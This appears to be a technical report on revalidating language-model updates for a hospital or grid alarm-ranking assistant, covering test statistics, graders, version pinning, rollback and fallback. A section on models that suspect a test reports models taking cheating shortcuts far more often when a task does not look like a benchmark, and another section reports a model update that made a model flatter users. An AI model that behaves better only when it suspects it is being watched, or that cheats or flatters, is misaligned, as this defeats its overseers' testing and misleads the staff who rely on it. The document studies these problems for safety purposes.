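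Repeated runs matter because a model's answers vary. Suppose the old version ranks an alarm list correctly 90% of the time and the new version 60%. A tester who runs each version once will see a right answer turn wrong only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4). If both versions are right 90% of the time, the tester will still see that flip 9% of the time. Xu and Wu checked this by picking one answer per question from each model. In 202 instances the answers to a question had reliably got worse, but the single answers showed the flip in only 87. The single answers also showed 88 flips where the full data did not confirm a decline.

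In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) found much the same with smaller open models. Single runs missed 42% of the reliably changed questions, and a quarter of the changes they flagged were noise. Three runs per question gave most of the reliability of ten, so three is a sensible minimum for routine cases. For a life-threatening case, the integrator might ask thirty times and require every answer to be correct. A single failed run also proves little. Chishti and colleagues saw a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail a security test the next. They suspected a silent change in the service, but ordinary variation could also explain the failure.

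Cacioli's results also support looking at subgroups. Llama 3.1 did better than Llama 3 overall but worse in physics, and Qwen 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 overall but worse in law. Chance could explain the number of questions on which Qwen got worse, so the Llama result is stronger evidence.

Testers would save work if they could predict which cases an update will break. Sheng and Lu tried several signals on six pairs of open models, including the model's confidence and the distance between the two versions' outputs. No signal worked best across all tasks and updates. The old version's low confidence did not fully explain the new errors, so an integrator can't skip the cases the old version answered with high confidence. Sheng and Lu also sketch a safeguard that sends risky cases back to the old model. This requires keeping the old model running and, for most of the signals, access to internals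 that hosted services do not expose.

### The product around the model

A model can rank alarms correctly and still break the assistant by formatting its answers differently. Xu and Wu found that the instruction-following score fell by 3.9 points from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol under strict marking, but by only 0.04 points when the marker ignored surface formatting, so almost all of the loss came from formatting. A person would hardly notice the change, but the assistant's software might not be able to read the answers. The integrator should therefore mark answers by the same rules its own software uses to read them.

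*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software company Verint replaced the model in a question-answering service with 5.3 million chats a month. Before measuring accuracy, the team dropped two models that could not reliably produce the required format. It was able to keep a third model by adding examples to the prompt.

A new model may also need a new prompt, but rewriting the prompt is another change that needs testing. The old prompt transferred better than Verint's team had expected. A prompt from an automatic optimiser raised estimated accuracy by 8 points on the company's own questions, but not on a public set. The model also declined to answer more often on both sets, and refusals on the company's questions rose from 2.1% to 7.5%. For an alarm assistant, a refusal is a failure, so the integrator should count refusals separately from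 wrong rankings.

### How many cases a comparison needs

An integrator can use a non-inferiority test to show that the new version is not worse than the old by more than a margin set beforehand. The simplest design scores each case +1 for a repair, −1 for a new error and 0 if both versions are right or both wrong. The average score equals the new accuracy minus the old. If repairs and new errors are equally common and together make up a share *q* of the cases, the number of cases needed is

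$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, q}{m^2}$$

Here *m* is the margin. The figure 1.96 limits to 2.5% the chance of passing a version that is worse by the whole margin, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of passing one that is exactly as good as the old. In the example, 140 of 2,000 cases differ, so *q* is 7%. With a margin of two points,

$$n = \frac{7.84 \times 0.07}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}370$$

If the integrator instead tested the two versions on different cases, 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 would replace *q* for versions that are 95% accurate. Each version would need about 1,860 cases, so staff would have to label about 3,720. Pairing reduces the number of cases needed because both versions fail on many of the same hard cases.

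The worked example passes this test. The new version is one point better, with a 95% interval from 0.2 points worse to 2.2 points better, well inside the margin. The new version would pass even if 30 of its new errors fell on children, because a non-inferiority test compares average performance. The integrator therefore needs separate criteria for subgroups and severe cases.

The same test does not work for small subgroups. With 100 children's alarms and the same share of differing cases, the interval extends about five points either way, which is too wide to rule out a two-point loss. Experienced staff should read every new error in such a group instead of relying on a percentage.

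No statistical rule can determine the margin. On a unit with 500 alarm lists a day, a two-point margin allows ten more wrong rankings a day. Halving the margin to one point quadruples the number of test cases needed, to about 5,500. A test with too few cases can also reject an acceptable update. If the new version is truly half a point worse and the margin is two points, a test with 1,370 cases would pass it only about 55% of the time.

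### Rare failures and the limits of testing

A different calculation applies to failures that should almost never happen, such as ranking a cardiac arrest below a low battery. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent cases is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 3,000 cases without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one case fails, the tester needs about 4,750 cases in total to have the same confidence.

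The test cases have to be emergencies, not alarms in general. If 10 alarms in 10,000 are emergencies, an operator would have to sift through three million alarms to find 3,000. Pooling records from many sites and writing artificial emergencies both help, but the test result then applies only to emergencies like those in the set, and invented cases tend to be tidier than real ones.

The rule of three also shows why no practical test campaign can demonstrate aviation's target of one failure in a billion hours. That would take three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one system or 34 years for ten thousand copies running continuously. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They also rejected the idea of running several separately written programs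 and multiplying their failure rates, because this is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that would take just as much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar limit the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If a system has run for some time without failing, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run as long again without failing is only about one half. On that evidence alone, a month of flawless alarm rankings would give about a 50% chance of another flawless month.

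Safety should therefore not depend on the model alone. If conventional code always puts life-threatening alarms at the top, engineers can check that code by ordinary means, and the model only has to be good enough to order the rest.

### Automated graders

Conventional code can compare the assistant's list with the agreed order. If the assistant explains its ranking in a sentence, the team also has to judge the explanation, and many teams use another language model to do so.

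Casey and colleagues checked such graders against three people. On the company's own questions, the best grader passed 90.5% of the right answers and also 37.5% of the wrong ones. The team had few wrong answers to go on, so the second figure could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 58%. A grader like this makes versions look more alike than they are. The gap it reports between two versions is the true gap multiplied by the difference between its two pass rates:

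$$0.905 - 0.375 = 0.53$$

A real loss of two points would therefore appear as a loss of about one, and an update could pass a non-inferiority test it should fail. In Verint's case, the team estimated the grader's error rates from the human judgements and included the uncertainty in the comparison. For one candidate, Amazon's Nova Lite, the resulting range was from 4.8 points worse to 6.4 points better on the company's questions, and the team dropped the model.

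Graders also change when their vendors update them. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, kept the grading instructions fixed and replaced only the model that judged how relevant search results were. Moving from Gemini 3.1 to 3.5 Flash Lite raised agreement with human judges, but 5.7% of judgements went from right to wrong. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini changed 28.0% of judgements from right to wrong. Yu and colleagues describe that figure as a share of the older grader's correct judgements, but it must be a share of all judgements, because accuracy fell from about 58% to 37%, a drop of more than a third.

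An integrator should keep the grader on a fixed version and check it against a set of human-graded answers. It should never replace the grader and the assistant's model at the same time, because it could not then tell which replacement had changed the score.

### Test sets that age

A frozen test set becomes less useful over time because the changing conditions that cause drift also make this year's alarms different from last year's. A set can also become too easy. Xu and Wu screened well-known public tests and rejected several because the newest models answered nearly every question consistently, so the answers could not show much change. Verint's team had to drop a public set because it produced too few wrong answers to check the graders.

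An operator should still keep its easy cases, because a new error would do the most harm in an emergency that every version has ranked correctly for three years. When the operator adds newer cases, as with the sentinel questions, it should report results for the old and new cases separately.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If engineers adjust the prompt until the frozen cases pass, the score no longer predicts performance on other cases. Some cases should be held back until the final comparison. Running any case on a hosted model sends it to the vendor, so the agreed answers should never leave the operator's computers.

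### Models that suspect a test

Test results are informative only if the model behaves the same way in service, and recent models often notice when they are being tested. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 with a system card, a document describing its safety tests. In 43% of the transcripts from one automated audit, the model's internal signals indicated that it treated the situation as a test and let this shape a choice, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. The blogger cheema reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) and objects that the card does not show whether the suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

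Claude Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with added safeguards. In a small experiment, the blogger peralice gave it a task that tempted it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, 2026). It took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added line said that the task was part of a benchmark. For Fable 5.1, the line made almost no difference (57% against 53%). The experiment was a few days' work on one artificial task, and ranking alarms offers fewer shortcuts than programming does. The result is still a concern, because a model that behaves best when its input suggests a test will look safer in revalidation than it is on the ward.

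The precautions take little effort. Stored alarm lists should reach the model in exactly the same format as live ones, with plausible current dates and no mention of a test. The integrator can then compare how often the two versions disagree on stored cases and on live ones. A large difference between the two rates would mean either that the stored cases no longer resemble those on the ward or that the model treats stored and live cases differently.

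### Why the vendor's tests do not replace the operator's

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users, went through more testing than most hospitals could afford. According to OpenAI, the update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened the main training signal, which had kept flattery in check. OpenAI had no release test for flattery. It gave good test results more weight than its expert testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision.

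The tests failed because the trial before release relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that OpenAI had just added to training, so a model that had learned to please people would do well. Other updates can have the same problem. Users' approval is a reasonable measure for a mass-market chatbot, but it doesn't show how well a model handles alarms. If nurses could comment on the list, a model trained to please might agree with a nurse that an urgent alarm is probably a loose sensor, and the nurse might well rate that answer highly.

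OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage two days after the rollout ended, and began restoring the old version a day later. An operator that had tested the model between those two changes would have approved a configuration that lasted only one more day. Revalidation results therefore need a date and a record of the detection tests run alongside them, so that a later reader can check that the service did not change during testing.

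OpenAI has since added tests for flattery and now treats behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. It also planned an optional early trial for users who want to give feedback. These steps make the same fault less likely to recur, but they don't add alarm lists to the company's tests.

### Shadow running

In a shadow run, the new version ranks every live alarm list, but staff see only the old version's ranking. This tests the new version on current cases, which no frozen set can fully represent, without a bad ranking harming anyone.

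Reviewers need to judge only the lists where the two versions put different alarms first. Where both put the same alarm first, they are both right or both wrong, so the case does not affect the comparison. If the unit produces 500 lists a day and the versions choose a different first alarm on 10% of them, reviewers would judge 700 lists over two weeks instead of 7,000. They should not know which version produced which order, because people who expect an improvement tend to find one.

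Running the old and new versions side by side has limits. Reviewers who read only the disagreements will miss every case where both versions make the same mistake. A two-week run may not include a rare event such as a cardiac arrest. Staff never see the new version's list, so the run cannot show whether they would trust it too much or too little. The run also sends live patient or grid data to a second model, which the operator's privacy and security rules have to allow.

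### Staged release and stopping rules

A hospital might start the new version on one ward for two weeks, extend it to three wards for two more weeks, and then switch the rest. The first ward should have experienced staff and a working fixed-priority display.

The team writes the stopping rules before the first stage, when nobody yet has a stake in finishing. One rule should require a stop after a single event, such as a life-threatening alarm appearing below a minor one. Others can use rates, such as how often nurses overrule the list. The team checks these rates every day, which raises the risk of a needless stop. If each daily check has a 5% chance of causing one and the days are independent, the chance of at least one in two weeks is 51%. A stricter daily limit reduces that risk. The limit need not be as strict as in a drug trial, because a needless stop does little harm while the old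 version is still available.

During a staged rollout, two versions run side by side for a month, so a nurse who moves between wards encounters two patterns of error. Bansal and colleagues found that players needed time to recover from one change in the pattern of errors. A short first stage with fixed staff is better than a long one with rotating shifts.

### Full or proportionate revalidation

The cautious policy is to repeat every step after every change, because even a minor version update can change behaviour substantially. The update from Llama 3 to 3.1 reliably changed the results on 21% of Cacioli's questions, not far below the 28% for a new generation of Qwen. Other minor updates have little effect. Between Gemini 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% of Yu's judgements went from right to wrong under the simpler of two grading prompts.

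Labeling the test cases costs far more than running them. Suppose the integrator runs 1,370 cases three times on both the old and new versions, for a total of 8,220 requests, and each request uses 1,000 input tokens and 1,500 output tokens. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, the run costs about $560. If two nurses each spend five minutes labeling every case, they need 228 hours in total, or roughly $13,700 at $60 an hour. The integrator can reuse the labels at the next update, so the first revalidation costs the most.

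Time may be scarcer than money. Collecting fresh labels, running simulator sessions, two weeks in shadow mode and a month of staged release could easily take nine weeks. Testing four snapshots a year would occupy the team for 36 weeks, and a vendor may not wait for the testing to finish. Verint's engineers report that vendors retire models about once a year and leave little time to migrate. A rule that requires every test for every update may lead an operator to test nothing properly, or to stay on a version with a known fault.

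A proportionate policy varies the later steps and keeps the frozen set for every change. For a use with consequences as serious as live alarm ranking, the minimum could look like this:

| What changed | Minimum before live use | Rough effort |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, precision or inference software | Frozen set on both versions, with many repeats of the severe cases | A day or two |
| Prompt or document library | The same, plus new cases on the edited topics | About a week |
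| Model snapshot | The same, plus recent cases, simulator sessions, shadow running and staged release | Up to nine weeks |

The integrator should be able to move a change down the table to a deeper level based on its results on the frozen set. If a supposedly harmless change of precision produces new errors on 2% of cases, the integrator should treat it as a new model, whatever the vendor calls it. This policy can miss errors in rare emergencies that the set does not contain, so staff should put the most effort into the severe cases when they build it.

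An operator can also revalidate less often by skipping versions. Xu and Wu compared two successive upgrades with a direct jump across both. On the mathematics test, 23% of the questions reliably changed at the first step and 24% at the second, but only 15% changed between the oldest model and the newest, because some changes cancelled out. Skipping the middle version would have meant testing once instead of twice and given staff fewer changes to get used to. An operator can skip a version only if the old one remains available until the newer one is ready.

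## Pinning a version, going back, and urgent patches

The host mostly decides how long an old version stays available. Version pinning keeps a system on one stated model version until the operator agrees to move. But all the large vendors retire their models, and a pin normally ends on the retirement date.

### Aliases, snapshots and retirement dates

Pinning a version starts with the model's name. An alias is unsuitable because the vendor can point it at a different model. For example, Google pointed gemini-flash-latest at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and at Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. A snapshot is a dated name meant to stay fixed, such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, which OpenAI lists beside the undated gpt-5. The integrator of the alarm-ranking assistant should request the snapshot.

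Some model names no longer show whether the version is fixed. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the company's models and their retirement dates, includes dated names such as claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929, but newer names such as claude-fable-5-2 have no date. If a name is undated, the integrator should ask for written confirmation of whether the version is fixed.

The company that hosts a model sets its retirement date, and may not be the company that trained it. Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from many vendors through Bedrock. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026, and *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* covers earlier ones. Google sells its Gemini models through a service for developers and through Google Cloud.

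| Service | Notice before retirement | Requests after retirement | Ways to keep the model longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least 6 months for generally available models and 3 for specialised variants, but as little as 2 weeks for previews. Safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these. | Fail | Dedicated capacity, in some cases |
| Anthropic | At least 60 days | Fail | None listed |
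| Google, developer service | No minimum in its changelog | Fail, or go to a newer model | None listed |
| Google Cloud | Date announced once the next stable version is out | Typically fail | None listed |
| Microsoft Azure | Date set at launch, normally 18 months ahead, with a reminder at least 60 days before | Fail, or go to a newer model, depending on the customer's setting | None, because Microsoft does not extend dates |
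| AWS Bedrock, newer models | 6 months or 45 days, depending on the model | Fail | Private arrangement with the model's vendor |
| AWS Bedrock, earlier models | At least 6 months | Fail | Private arrangement with the model's vendor |

Some recent retirements came with less notice than these terms suggest. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI gave customers three months to stop using its dated snapshots of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although it promises six months' notice for generally available models. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore, AWS lists notice on 10 October and removal on 13 November, only 34 days later.

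The same snapshot can also last longer on one service than on another. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own service on 30 November 2026, but Bedrock customers can use it until 8 April 2027, possibly at a higher price from January. An integrator can gain several months by choosing its host carefully. Moving to another host later changes the serving stack, so the integrator has to test the model again.

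### Retirement by rerouting

Google's developer service has begun routing requests for retired models to newer ones. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated gemini-3.7-flash, which had been generally available for 56 days, and started sending its requests to gemini-3.8-flash. Google announced both changes in a single changelog entry.

On 18 September, Google told customers that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and that it would serve them until further notice. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes Google's announcements, Google deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash on 2 November and began rerouting requests for both on 1 December. It plans to reroute requests for Gemini 4 Argon on 15 December, two weeks after announcing the change and 63 days after releasing the model.

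Google announces these updates, but software that checks only whether it received an answer will not detect the change. Requests for 2.5 Flash now go to 3.5 Flash-Lite, which ignores custom temperature settings, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite*. If the alarm assistant had used a temperature of zero to keep its rankings steady, it would lose that setting without an error message. Google also warns that the replacement for Argon can spend longer reasoning on complex tasks, so an assistant that waits only five seconds for a ranking might show none.

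Google's cloud platform seems to treat the same model names differently. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed 3.7 Flash and 3.5 Flash as supported on 16 November, more than five weeks after the developer service began rerouting them. An integrator that needs a stable version should ask about rerouting before it chooses between the two services.

On Azure, customers with standard deployments choose whether a deployment upgrades when Microsoft adopts a new default version, upgrades when its current version retires, or never upgrades and stops working at retirement. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice of a new default, and customers can switch back until the old version retires.

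The setting that never changes the model version is the safest for the alarm assistant, provided the assistant shows the fixed-priority list whenever a request fails. With either of the other settings, an untested model can start ranking alarms. When Microsoft retired two versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2026, it upgraded standard deployments to GPT-5.1, which it had not previously offered as a standard deployment in any region. A hospital that had to process its data within one region could not have tested GPT-5.1 there before the upgrade.

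### Model lifetimes and equipment lifetimes

Recent models have lasted from 56 days (Gemini 3.7 Flash) to about 29 months (the August 2024 GPT-4o snapshot). Claude Opus 4.1 lasted a year, and GPT-5 will have lasted 16 months when OpenAI shuts it down on 11 December 2026.

Critical equipment lasts much longer than a vendor's model. *Guide to Industrial Control Systems (ICS) Security*, from the US standards institute NIST (2015), puts the life of a control-system component at 10 to 15 years. Hospitals often keep patient monitors for about a decade, and airliners commonly fly for more than 20 years. If every model lasted 18 months, a control system in service for 15 years would need ten models. At up to nine weeks of revalidation each, testing them would take up to 90 weeks.

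Nine weeks is 63 days, slightly longer than Anthropic's minimum notice, so integrators should plan from the earliest possible retirement date instead of waiting for the notice. For example, Anthropic will not retire Claude Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027. An integrator that needs nine weeks and wants four weeks in reserve should start testing a replacement by about 23 June.

The replacement may not be available that early. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before a model retires, because a better one may appear in the meantime. Customers with reserved capacity can test the replacement in their own region for only about 30 days. Azure's government clouds usually support one version of a model at a time, with a 30-day overlap, which is too short for a public utility or hospital that needs nine weeks.

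A bedside assistant may need even longer. If the new model requires a new 510(k), the FDA aims to decide within 90 days, not counting the days it spends waiting for the maker's answers. The integrator would have to finish its tests and file months before the old model's retirement.

### What a pin leaves free to move

While a pin lasts, it fixes only part of the serving stack. Microsoft says the weights and programming interface of a generally available model are fixed. It also says security patches to the software running the model don't affect its output, but gives no test results to support this. The 2025 compiler fault at Anthropic is a reason to doubt that claim. Filters and hardware can also change while the pinned name stays the same, as the hardware did at Parasail.

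The programming interface is versioned separately from the model. Anthropic removed the temperature setting and two related ones from the interface version dated 21 October 2026, and requests that still include them return an error. An integrator that updates its software library could therefore break a working assistant without changing the model. Newer Claude models reject any temperature other than the default, even through earlier versions of the interface, so the border-input test, which needs a temperature of zero, cannot be run on them.

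Anything the integrator stores with the vendor can disappear while the pinned model stays available. OpenAI set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for its model-testing tools and for reusable prompts stored on its servers. An integrator that kept its approved prompt and test cases only there would lose much of its baseline, even though its pinned model still worked.

The integrator should therefore pin every layer it can, including the interface version, the region, the request settings and the filter configuration, and keep its own copy of each. Detection tests have to cover the layers it can't pin.

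### Stronger forms of control

| Form of control | What it costs | Capability lag | Who patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated deployment | Payment for reserved capacity, whether or not the operator uses it | None at first, but it grows if the operator keeps an old version | The vendor or host |
| Open weights on the operator's own machines | Hardware and skilled staff | About three months for the best models, more for small ones | The operator or integrator |
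| Weights in escrow | Storage, regular test runs, and hardware to run the model after release | None when deposited, then growing | The vendor until release, then the operator |

In a dedicated deployment, the host reserves computing capacity for one customer. Microsoft does not upgrade such deployments automatically, but their models still retire on schedule. OpenAI may sell dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date, and AWS lets customers and vendors make private arrangements. Both options depend on negotiation, and a small hospital has little bargaining power. An operator using AWS has to reserve capacity early, because AWS accepts no new reservations once a model enters its notice period.

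Reserved capacity is also much more than the alarm assistant needs. At 500 lists a day and 2,500 tokens a list, the assistant would use about 14 tokens a second on average, while one unit of Google's reserved capacity for Gemini 4 Hydrogen supplies 685. The customer pays for the unused capacity without gaining any control over the serving software.

Running an open-weight model on its own machines gives the operator control of every layer but costs more. If two servers cost $60,000 each and last five years, and half an engineer's time costs $75,000 a year, the total is $99,000 a year. Ranking the same 500 lists a day with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost about $12,400 a year, assuming 1,000 input and 1,500 output tokens per list. Most of the extra cost is the engineer, so an integrator that shared the servers and the engineer among ten hospitals could bring the cost per hospital below that of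 the hosted model.

Open models are also less capable. Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates that the best one, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public closed models, and that the best American one is about six months behind. A model small enough for a hospital's server would be further behind. The lag may matter little for alarm ranking, since an operator that spends months on revalidation never runs the newest model. The operator can use its own frozen test set to check whether the smaller model is good enough.

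The operator also has to patch the software. In 2025, vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, had a flaw (CVE-2025-32444) with the maximum severity score of 10. It let attackers run their own code on servers using one optional component. The host's staff would deal with such a flaw for a hosted model, but an operator with its own servers has to notice the warning, decide whether it applies, and retest the assistant after the fix.

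Hosting providers retire open-weight models too. AWS will remove many of them from Bedrock on 30 March 2027, including several of Meta's Llama models. But users of these models can download the same weights and run them elsewhere, which customers of a closed model cannot do.

Under an escrow agreement, the vendor deposits a copy of the weights with a neutral third party, which releases it to the customer if an agreed event occurs, such as the vendor's bankruptcy. Software companies have long done this with source code, but none of the five companies offers it for models on its lifecycle pages. Vendors guard their weights because anyone who stole them could run the model without paying.

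Weights alone are also not enough to restore the service. The operator would need the inference software, tokenizer, system prompt, filters and suitable chips, and some vendors run their models on chips they design themselves. An escrow agent should therefore run the deposited model regularly and compare its answers with stored ones. Even then, setting up the service could take weeks, so escrow protects an operator if the vendor collapses but is too slow for reversing a bad update within hours.

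Anthropic has made a weaker promise to everyone. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), it committed to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Its list of retirements adds that it "hopes to make past models publicly available again", but sets no date. Anthropic does not promise to run an old model for a customer, hand over a copy, or preserve the serving stack around the weights. The commitment therefore gives an operator no way to return to an earlier version, though it could help accident investigators who want to rerun a logged alarm list, if Anthropic agreed to cooperate.

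### Rollback, step by step

If the integrator controls the model name and the old version is still available, rollback can work like this.

1. Decide. The procedure names people who can act at any hour. A charge nurse or shift controller should be able to turn the assistant off alone, and an engineer on call at the integrator should be able to change the model version. After a silent update, the operator has to use the fallback until the vendor restores the old version.

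2. Switch to the fixed-priority list. Staff do this before anyone starts the repair, so that a slow rollback does not prolong the danger.

3. Check that the old version still answers. AWS may withdraw a customer's access to a model in its notice period after 15 days without use. Azure customers cannot deploy a deprecated version from a new subscription, even within the same organisation, so a backup account opened in an emergency would not have it. Sending a few sentinel questions to the old version every day keeps access open and confirms that it works.

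4. Restore the rest of the configuration. The integrator brings back the prompt, settings, interface version, document library and the code that reads the answers. If it restores only the model, the old version may receive a prompt written for the new one, a combination that nobody has tested.

5. Repair the data. Suppose the assistant writes a summary of each patient's recent alarms and includes it in the next request. Summaries written by the faulty version would continue to influence the restored one. Staff have to delete or rebuild them from the original alarm records, without losing alarms that arrived after the update.

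6. Test and switch. With 200 sentinel lists run three times each, ten at a time and ten seconds per answer, the test takes ten minutes. If it passes, the engineer changes the model name in the configuration.

7. Prevent another upgrade. On Azure, for example, the integrator has to change the setting that moved the deployment forward. Regulators took the same precaution with the A320, when they barred airlines from reinstalling the faulty software.

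8. Review what people did in the meantime. If the faulty version ran for four hours on a unit with 500 lists a day, it ranked about 83 lists. If a comparison with the old version shows a different first alarm on 10% of them, staff have about eight cases to check at the bedside.

A prepared integrator could finish the first seven steps within an hour. Moving a reserved Azure deployment to another version in place takes 20 to 30 minutes. Reversing an update can take much longer when the vendor has to do it, as in April 2025, when OpenAI took 24 hours.

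Step 8 is necessary because rollback restores the software but does not undo its effects. A nurse may have given a drug to patients in the wrong order, or a controller may have disconnected customers to relieve a line that was not in danger. The most important cases may be those where nobody acted because an urgent alarm was far down the list. The operator can find these cases only if it logged every alarm list with the ranking that staff saw.

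### Fallback and the skills it needs

Fallback is usually faster than rollback and does not depend on the vendor. The alarm assistant's fallback, the fixed-priority display, should run all the time and receive the same alarms as the assistant. A display that staff must first install or reconnect is of little use in an emergency. The fallback display should not share a server, network link or cloud account with the assistant, because one fault could then disable both.

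Working without the assistant takes skills that it normally makes unnecessary. Under pressure, a nurse has to recognise which of several alarms share a cause, and a controller has to work out from raw breaker and voltage messages which line failed first. ISA-18.2, a standard for managing alarms in process plants, gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes per operator as an example of an alarm flood. If 30 alarms arrive in ten minutes and a controller needs 20 seconds to assess each, assessing them leaves no time to act. The fallback plan therefore needs a second person to call, especially if the organisation cut staff after introducing the assistant.

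An operator needs to practice its fallback plan to find out whether it works. When GitHub (2026) closed GitHub Models, a service for calling AI models from many vendors, it gave 29 days' notice and scheduled two short interruptions before the final date so that customers could prepare. An operator can copy this by turning the assistant off for an hour each month, on different shifts, with extra staff present. It should measure how long staff take to find the most urgent alarm. If that time increases, staff are losing the skill and need more training before the operator relies on the fallback.

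### Patches that cannot wait

Pinning protects an operator from untested changes, but it can leave a known security flaw in place. Installing a patch immediately is also risky. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty data file to its software on Windows computers. Machines that loaded it crashed, and many crashed again each time they restarted. Microsoft estimated that the file disabled about 8.5 million computers, including many at hospitals and airlines.

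CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review* (2024) puts the release at 04:09 UTC and the withdrawal at 05:27, 78 minutes later. Withdrawing the file protected machines that had not yet loaded it, but many that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to receive the correction. Technicians had to start these machines in a special mode and delete the file, often by hand, and often after finding the recovery key for an encrypted disk. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

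Pinning did not help either. Customers could run CrowdStrike's main program one or two releases behind, but the faulty file was part of a separate stream of threat data that went to everyone. CrowdStrike later promised to release such files in stages and give customers more control over them. An operator that pins a model is in a similar position if the host can still update its filters.

Recovery is somewhat different with a hosted model, because the vendor's correction reaches all its customers at once and there are no model files to repair on their machines. But the assistant's own software could keep crashing after the vendor restores the old model if it saved a malformed answer and reads it again at each start. The integrator should make sure staff can start the assistant with its stored answers cleared.

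The pressure to patch quickly increased in 2026. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that researchers and companies had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by mid-November, or over 300 a day. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI, but the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. An operator can therefore limit its emergency work to the few flaws in its own systems that attackers are exploiting, although it cannot always identify them in time.

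Hurried patches can cause outages. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, separate outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching of flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack caused them. The NSA's outage supports testing even urgent patches, but the outages as a group do not show that patching is failing generally.

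### An emergency path

An operator needs a written procedure for changes that can't wait for full revalidation, such as a security patch for the assistant's server or a new model version that fixes a dangerous flaw.

1. Check that it is an emergency. Staff ask whether attackers are using the flaw, whether they could reach this system, and what would happen if the operator waited. A flaw in a feature the assistant does not use can wait for the ordinary procedure.

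2. Add compensating controls, which reduce the risk while the flaw remains. Engineers can block the network path an attacker would need, turn off the affected feature, or take the assistant out of service and use the fixed-priority list. These controls may make the patch less urgent.

3. Run limited tests. For a new model version, the team could run 60 severe alarm lists 30 times each. That makes 1,800 requests, which take half an hour at ten at a time and ten seconds each. By the rule of three, a clean result on 60 different cases shows only that the failure rate on such cases is probably below 5%. That is enough to catch a broken version but not to approve it for permanent use.

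4. Get two approvals. One person answers for the technical side and another for patients, flights or the grid. Both sign a record of what the team tested and what it left out.

5. Install on one machine or ward first. If the operator has two servers that can replace each other, it patches one, isolates the other and watches the first for an hour or more. A fault like CrowdStrike's would then disable one server and leave the other able to take over.

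6. Complete the revalidation by a fixed date. If the team misses the date, the assistant goes out of service until the tests are complete.

These steps apply only to the operator's own decisions. OpenAI reserves the right to retire models faster for safety or compliance reasons, and Microsoft can retire a model at shorter notice in an emergency. The operator then has no time to test and has to use its fallback.

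Adopting a new model will rarely be an emergency for the alarm assistant, because staff can always return to the fixed-priority list. Patches to the underlying servers and networks are more urgent, since the conventional display depends on them too. An operator should count how often it uses the emergency path. If it does so every week, it is installing most patches after only limited testing, and it needs either more people to test them or fewer programs to patch.

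### When the model itself disappears

A vendor can also lose the right to offer a model. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the case as part of what has become a licensing system in practice, although the executive order behind the government's voluntary testing framework disclaims any licensing requirement.

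The interruption lasted 19 days. On a unit that produces 500 lists a day, an alarm assistant built on one of the two models would have left 9,500 lists unranked. Neither a pinned snapshot nor the vendor's notice period would have helped, because a government order overrides both. An operator that still had access to an approved older model from the same vendor could have rolled back to it, since the order covered only the newest two. This is a reason to build on a model somewhat behind the frontier, at least where an older one passes the tests.

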